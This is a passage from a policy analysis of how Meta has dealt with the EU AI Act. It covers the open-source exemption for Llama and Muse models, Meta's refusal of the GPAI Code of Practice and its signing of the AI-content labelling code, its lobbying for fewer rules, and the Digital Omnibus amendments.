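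If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and someone else sells a product there that contains the model, the seller becomes the model's provider. The seller would then need a copyright policy and a training summary for a model whose training data it may never have seen. The guidelines require the exclusion to be "clear and unequivocal" and to cover products meant for the EU market. Meta's exclusion for Llama 4 probably does not meet that test. It bars companies based in the EU but expressly exempts the end users of products that contain Llama 4, so an American firm can sell such a product in Europe without breaking the licence. Meta would therefore probably remain the provider, with the duties it may have hoped to avoid.

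### The dates, and the models Meta offers now

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission does not expect them to retrain those models if that is impossible or disproportionately hard. This grace period covers Llama 2 and Llama 3, and also Llama 4 if it counts as having been on the EU market. Later fine-tuning by Meta does not end the grace period, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same main training run as one model.

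Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By then, Llama was no longer Meta's main model family. In August 2026, Meta still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site, alongside a newer family called Muse. Meta had released the first Muse Spark model in April with closed weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It then resumed releasing some of its weights, under varying terms.

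Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers, fits the exemption best. Meta released its weights in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no user limit, no list of forbidden uses and no exclusion of Europeans. The model is very likely below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because by the rule of thumb a model of this size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach it, well above the count for Llama 4 Scout.

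Muse Spark Open may well be over the threshold. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of the model's weights on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, so training it on about 40 trillion tokens would cross the threshold. The announcement gives no figure for tokens or computation, but Scout was reportedly trained on 40 trillion tokens a year and a half earlier, and the Commission also counts the computation used for later training and for generating private synthetic data. Meta could reply that the model is not among the most advanced. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) calls it the strongest American open model by some margin but places American open models behind the best Chinese ones.

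The licence is likely to rule out the exemption anyway. Meta describes "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", which implies that some developers have to pay or negotiate. The Commission considers charging for use above a certain scale to be a way of making money from the model, which is enough to disqualify it. The announcement mentions no exclusion for the EU. Anyone can get the weights through Hugging Face, and Nebius, one of the companies hosting the model, is based in Amsterdam. So Meta appears to have placed Muse Spark Open on the EU market after the grace period's cut-off and to be subject to the full set of duties.

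Meta keeps its strongest models closed, or at least has not committed to opening them. In September it had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, and Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that it wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Some of the closed models reached Europe late. Meta first sold access to Muse Spark 1.1 as a preview only in the United States, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. On 7 December 2026, Meta launched its personal agent, also called Muse, for adults in the EU (GeekRadar, *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls*, 2026). Building a model into an app that Europeans can use counts as placing the model on the market, so Meta must meet the Act's obligations for whatever model runs the agent. If that model is one of the closed ones, the open-source exemption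 does not apply.

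## The case for fewer rules after the Act was passed

Once the Act was law, Meta could no longer win the argument about where to put the duties. It broadened its public case to argue that Europe has too many digital rules of every kind, sometimes without mentioning the rules for models. Reinisch's speech in Brussels on 24 March 2026 is the fullest version of this argument under his own name.

### Five minutes in Brussels

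Reinisch had five minutes to welcome the guests, according to the programme of Meta's *Brussels AI Symposium*, so he could only sketch an argument. He began with Europe's uncertainty about its economy and security. He said that Europe needs resilience, that innovation drives the growth that pays for it, and that AI may be the most important driver of both.

Reinisch then offered what he called "uncomfortable truths". Among the most capable systems, AI is becoming "a two-horse race between the United States and China", and the outcome will help decide whether the technology reflects Western democratic values. Europe can't count on even a distant third place, because India and the Middle East are investing heavily and adopting AI fast.

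Reinisch saw a case for some forms of digital sovereignty, but thought Europe would miss its chance if it waited until it could build every layer of the technology itself. He thought Europe had "a relevance crisis" more than a sovereignty crisis. He had more sympathy for simplification, the EU's current effort to trim its own rules, but called the execution "underwhelming", partly because the people reforming the rules are often the ones who have just written them. He proposed that Europe build on its science, design and engineering to make products that people trust, and gave the example of the smart glasses that Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica.

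He first named a bad rule at this point, the one on replaceable batteries, which he thought unsuited to glasses. He never mentioned the AI Act or open models.

The battery example barely supports his argument, because an EU exemption for smart glasses would benefit Meta and its partner but bring Europe no closer to training a frontier model. Reinisch could reply that he wants Europe to compete in products instead, but then the race he opened with matters less than he suggested.

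It is odder that he left out open models, because they are probably an American company's best answer to European concerns about sovereignty. A European ministry that has downloaded Llama can keep running it whatever Meta or the US government decides. Perhaps the subject had become awkward, since Meta released Muse Spark with closed weights the following month. That is a guess, though, and he may simply not have had time in a five-minute welcome.

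Reinisch had spoken in Paris four months earlier. The final programme, Artefact's *Adopt AI Grand Palais 2025* (2025), added a second speaker, Roxanne Varza, director of the start-up campus Station F. It also dropped the word "regulation" from the talk's title, which became "Europe at the AI Crossroads: Unlocking our Full Potential". At the same summit, President Macron told public authorities and industry, "We have to stop being naïve," and urged them to support European AI systems, Science|Business reported.

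### From privacy rules to a pause

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Daniel Ek, then the head of Spotify, had made the case for open models in August 2024, the month the Act entered into force. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (Zuckerberg and Ek, 2024), they argued that open models spread power more widely and give institutions more control over their data. They warned that "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" would stifle young technologies such as open-source AI.

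Zuckerberg and Ek never name the AI Act, although their description sounds like it. Their concrete complaint is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Regulators had told Meta to delay training its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Zuckerberg and Ek wrote that Meta had broken no law and that the regulators could not agree on how to proceed. They said Meta would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in Europe because of this uncertainty. Joëlle Pineau's complaint to Table.Briefings a month later was also about which data companies may use for training.

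According to Meta's March 2026 submission to the Commission, the European Data Protection Board, where national privacy regulators settle common positions, eventually approved the legal mechanism that Meta had proposed at the start. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would notify users in the EU and link to a form for objecting (Fortune, 2025). By Meta's count, the affair caused a year's delay for Europeans. That is a fair complaint against slow and divided regulators, but scrapping every model duty in the AI Act would not have shortened the delay.

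Meta made a more direct request in Germany, where lobbyists must record what they ask of the government and parliament. In its entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2026), Meta's German subsidiary asks for a pause in implementing the Act, an extension of the enforcement process, and better coherence with EU copyright law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. It sent its first paper to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025 and others to members of the Bundestag and the economy ministry within a month. It sent another to the digital ministry on 26 March 2026, two days after Reinisch's speech. The entry lists no individual author.

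Requests for a delay came from Europe as well as the United States. In July 2025, 44 chief executives of European companies asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to postpone the model rules for two years, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

### The code that Meta refused

The Commission published the GPAI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it to turn the Act's rather general duties into concrete steps. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter sets out how to comply with EU copyright law and, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, includes a request that companies not train on pirated material. The safety and security chapter covers only models with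 systemic risk and describes how to manage those risks.

Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the Code. He objected that it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also predicted that it would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe.

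Meta's refusal to sign the Code leaves its duties under the Act unchanged but changes how it has to prove that it complies. Signatories can point to the Code, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted as adequate. Meta has to find some other adequate means of persuading the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can also expect more inspections. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

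Most of Meta's competitors signed. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies at the start, among them Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. A later list from the European Commission has 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Google signed even though it shared some of Meta's worries and was more specific about them. It named departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to BigDATAwire's *EU's AI Act Enters New Enforcement Phase* (2025). Mistral was one of the firms whose fears had helped turn France against binding rules in 2023. It also publishes model weights, so a company can evidently release open models and still sign.

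There is a respectable reason to refuse to sign the Code, however. If it really demands more than the Act, a signatory takes on obligations that the legislators never imposed, while Meta can do only what the Act requires. Refusing also carried little risk in July 2025, because fines were a year away and Meta's older models had a grace period. Muse Spark Open may have changed that, because if the model is over the threshold for systemic risk, Meta has to show, using its own methods, that it manages the model's systemic risks.

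How much this affects Meta depends on the AI Office, which has a small staff for the job. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, mentions the office's "lack of capacities" and hopes it won't spend its energy on niche concerns. His colleague Michael McNamara fears that Washington will treat enforcement as an attack on American business. The American government had already accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal to sign.

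### The code that Meta signed

On 28 July 2026, a year after Kaplan's refusal, Reinisch announced that Meta would sign a different code under the same Act. The code supports Article 50, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content and deployers to disclose certain kinds of it, such as deepfakes.

| | GPAI Code of Practice | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The model itself | What AI systems produce |
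| Main demands | Documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, management of systemic risk | Machine-readable marks from providers, visible labels from deployers |
| Duties behind it | Articles 53 and 55 | Article 50 |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Meta's decision | Refused | Signed the section for providers |

Providers must mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark (PPC Land, *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*, 2026). Free-form text needs a watermark if it is longer than 200 tokens. Providers must also offer a tool for detecting their marks, and a company of Meta's size must make it free. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed Meta among the 103 signatories of the providers' section, but not among the 219 signatories of the deployers' section.

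In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch presents the decision as a continuation of work that Meta began in February 2024, when it set out how it would label AI content on its platforms. He also warns that "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" would overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. The Italian columnist De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, saw the signature as a change of heart by a company that had fought European rules on ideological grounds and had evidently come to see that the European scheme was intelligent. The announcement shows little sign of such a change.

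A simpler explanation is that the legal duties were five days away and Meta had already started on the engineering. Signing also fits the company's 2023 position reasonably well, since Article 50 places duties on AI systems and the people who use them, while Meta had objected to duties on models. Meta also did not withdraw its larger request for a pause, which the Lobbyregister (2026) still showed on 31 August, a month after the announcement. The signature is evidence that Meta will accept a European code when the terms suit it, but poor evidence that Meta or Reinisch has changed position on the model rules.

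### Do rules hold Europe back?

In his speech, Reinisch assumed that regulation had contributed to Europe's digital decline. Meta had tried to prove this in its March submission to the Commission, where it called the evidence "unequivocal" and the regulatory framework "a primary cause" of the decline.

Meta's most direct evidence is its own delayed products. Meta says that regulatory uncertainty delayed its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months, and that Europeans at first got only a text chatbot. The assistant on its smart glasses came a year late. Meta knows its reasons better than outsiders do, but it also decides when to launch, and a delay is useful to a company lobbying against the rules. The chatbot arrived in March 2025, over four months before the model duties applied, so those duties could have contributed to the delay only if Meta was anticipating them. Some of Meta's other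 examples have nothing to do with AI, such as its two-year halt in selling virtual reality headsets in Germany because of an antitrust dispute.

Meta's investment figures look more impressive. It reports that between 2020 and 2025, 34% of €1.33 trillion in American venture capital went to AI, compared with 18% of €252 billion in the EU. That is about €452 billion against €45 billion, a tenfold gap. But the United States had more than five times as much venture capital overall, and AI's larger share accounts for the remaining factor of just under two. Rules about AI could explain some of the difference in AI's share, but they can hardly explain why Europe has so little venture capital in general. Digital rules as a whole might explain more of that shortfall, though its size suggests a shortage of investors as well.

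The count of notable AI models has a similar weakness. Meta gives 40 for the United States, 15 for China and three for the EU in 2024, before any of the Act's duties for models applied. Much of the decline in Europe's productivity relative to America's also came before the GDPR and the AI Act. Thirty years ago European workers produced about 95% as much as Americans, and now they produce less than 80% as much.

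The best evidence in the submission is a 2025 working paper by the economists Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman. They found that the number of American venture investments in Europe fell by more than 20% after the GDPR took effect. This is good reason to think that a digital law can reduce investment in Europe. But the GDPR covers nearly every company that handles personal data, while the model duties cover a much smaller group of developers, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure to them.

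Meta also quotes Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, as saying "We regulate too much, but we don't invest enough." His point about regulation supports Meta, but he also names low investment as a cause. Meta itself points to others, calling the unfinished single market the biggest barrier and noting that €300 billion of European savings flow abroad each year. It blames regulation for the unfinished market too, mainly because rules and enforcement differ between countries. But one law for the whole EU, with one supervisor for the models, should reduce that problem. Walt (2025), in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*, raises another possibility, that Europe's tech culture drives start-ups and talented people away.

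Meta has a decent case that privacy law and divided regulators have slowed it down. Its case that the model duties have held Europe back is weak, because the duties are too new for anyone to know their effect. Bertuzzi expects them to delay the arrival of some of the most advanced models in Europe by a few weeks, and thinks this might be worth it if Europeans can trust the models they get. That is also a forecast, but of a delay much shorter than 18 months.

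### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The simplification that Reinisch found underwhelming had causes beyond the technology industry's complaints. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, many leaders in von der Leyen's own party thought the EU had regulated too much in her first term, especially on climate. The Commission promised to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses by 2030, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones.

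The result for the AI Act was the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the day before Reinisch's post. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay of the high-risk duties its most consequential change. Those deadlines move to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, and gives generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. It adds rules too, including a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

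The Omnibus did not change the core duties for general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August, as scheduled. It delayed many of the duties for high-risk uses, so a software firm that builds a CV-screening tool on Llama has more time to comply, but Meta, as the model's provider, does not. This is nearly the reverse of what Meta had asked for in 2023.

Meta does get a single supervisor for some of its products. The AI Office alone now oversees a system when the same company develops both the system and the model it is built on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). If Meta's personal agent runs on a Meta model, as seems likely, the company should deal with fewer national authorities under the Act. That addresses part of its complaint about fragmentation, but it also gives the AI Office more power over Meta.

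The EU's data protection supervisor recorded in the minutes of a meeting that spring that Meta welcomed the Digital Omnibus and supported further simplification (EDPS, 2026). A companion proposal on data may matter more to the company than the changes to the Act. According to EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would clarify that training AI can be a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, a ground for using personal data without asking for consent. Zuckerberg and Ek complained about this kind of legal uncertainty in 2024.

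That proposal has met more resistance. Heise's *Digital "Omnibus"* reports that almost all the groups in the European Parliament warned against weakening protections in favour of "Big Tech". Commissioner Virkkunen has responded to such criticism by saying that "simplification does not mean softening our safeguards", as quoted in European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback*.
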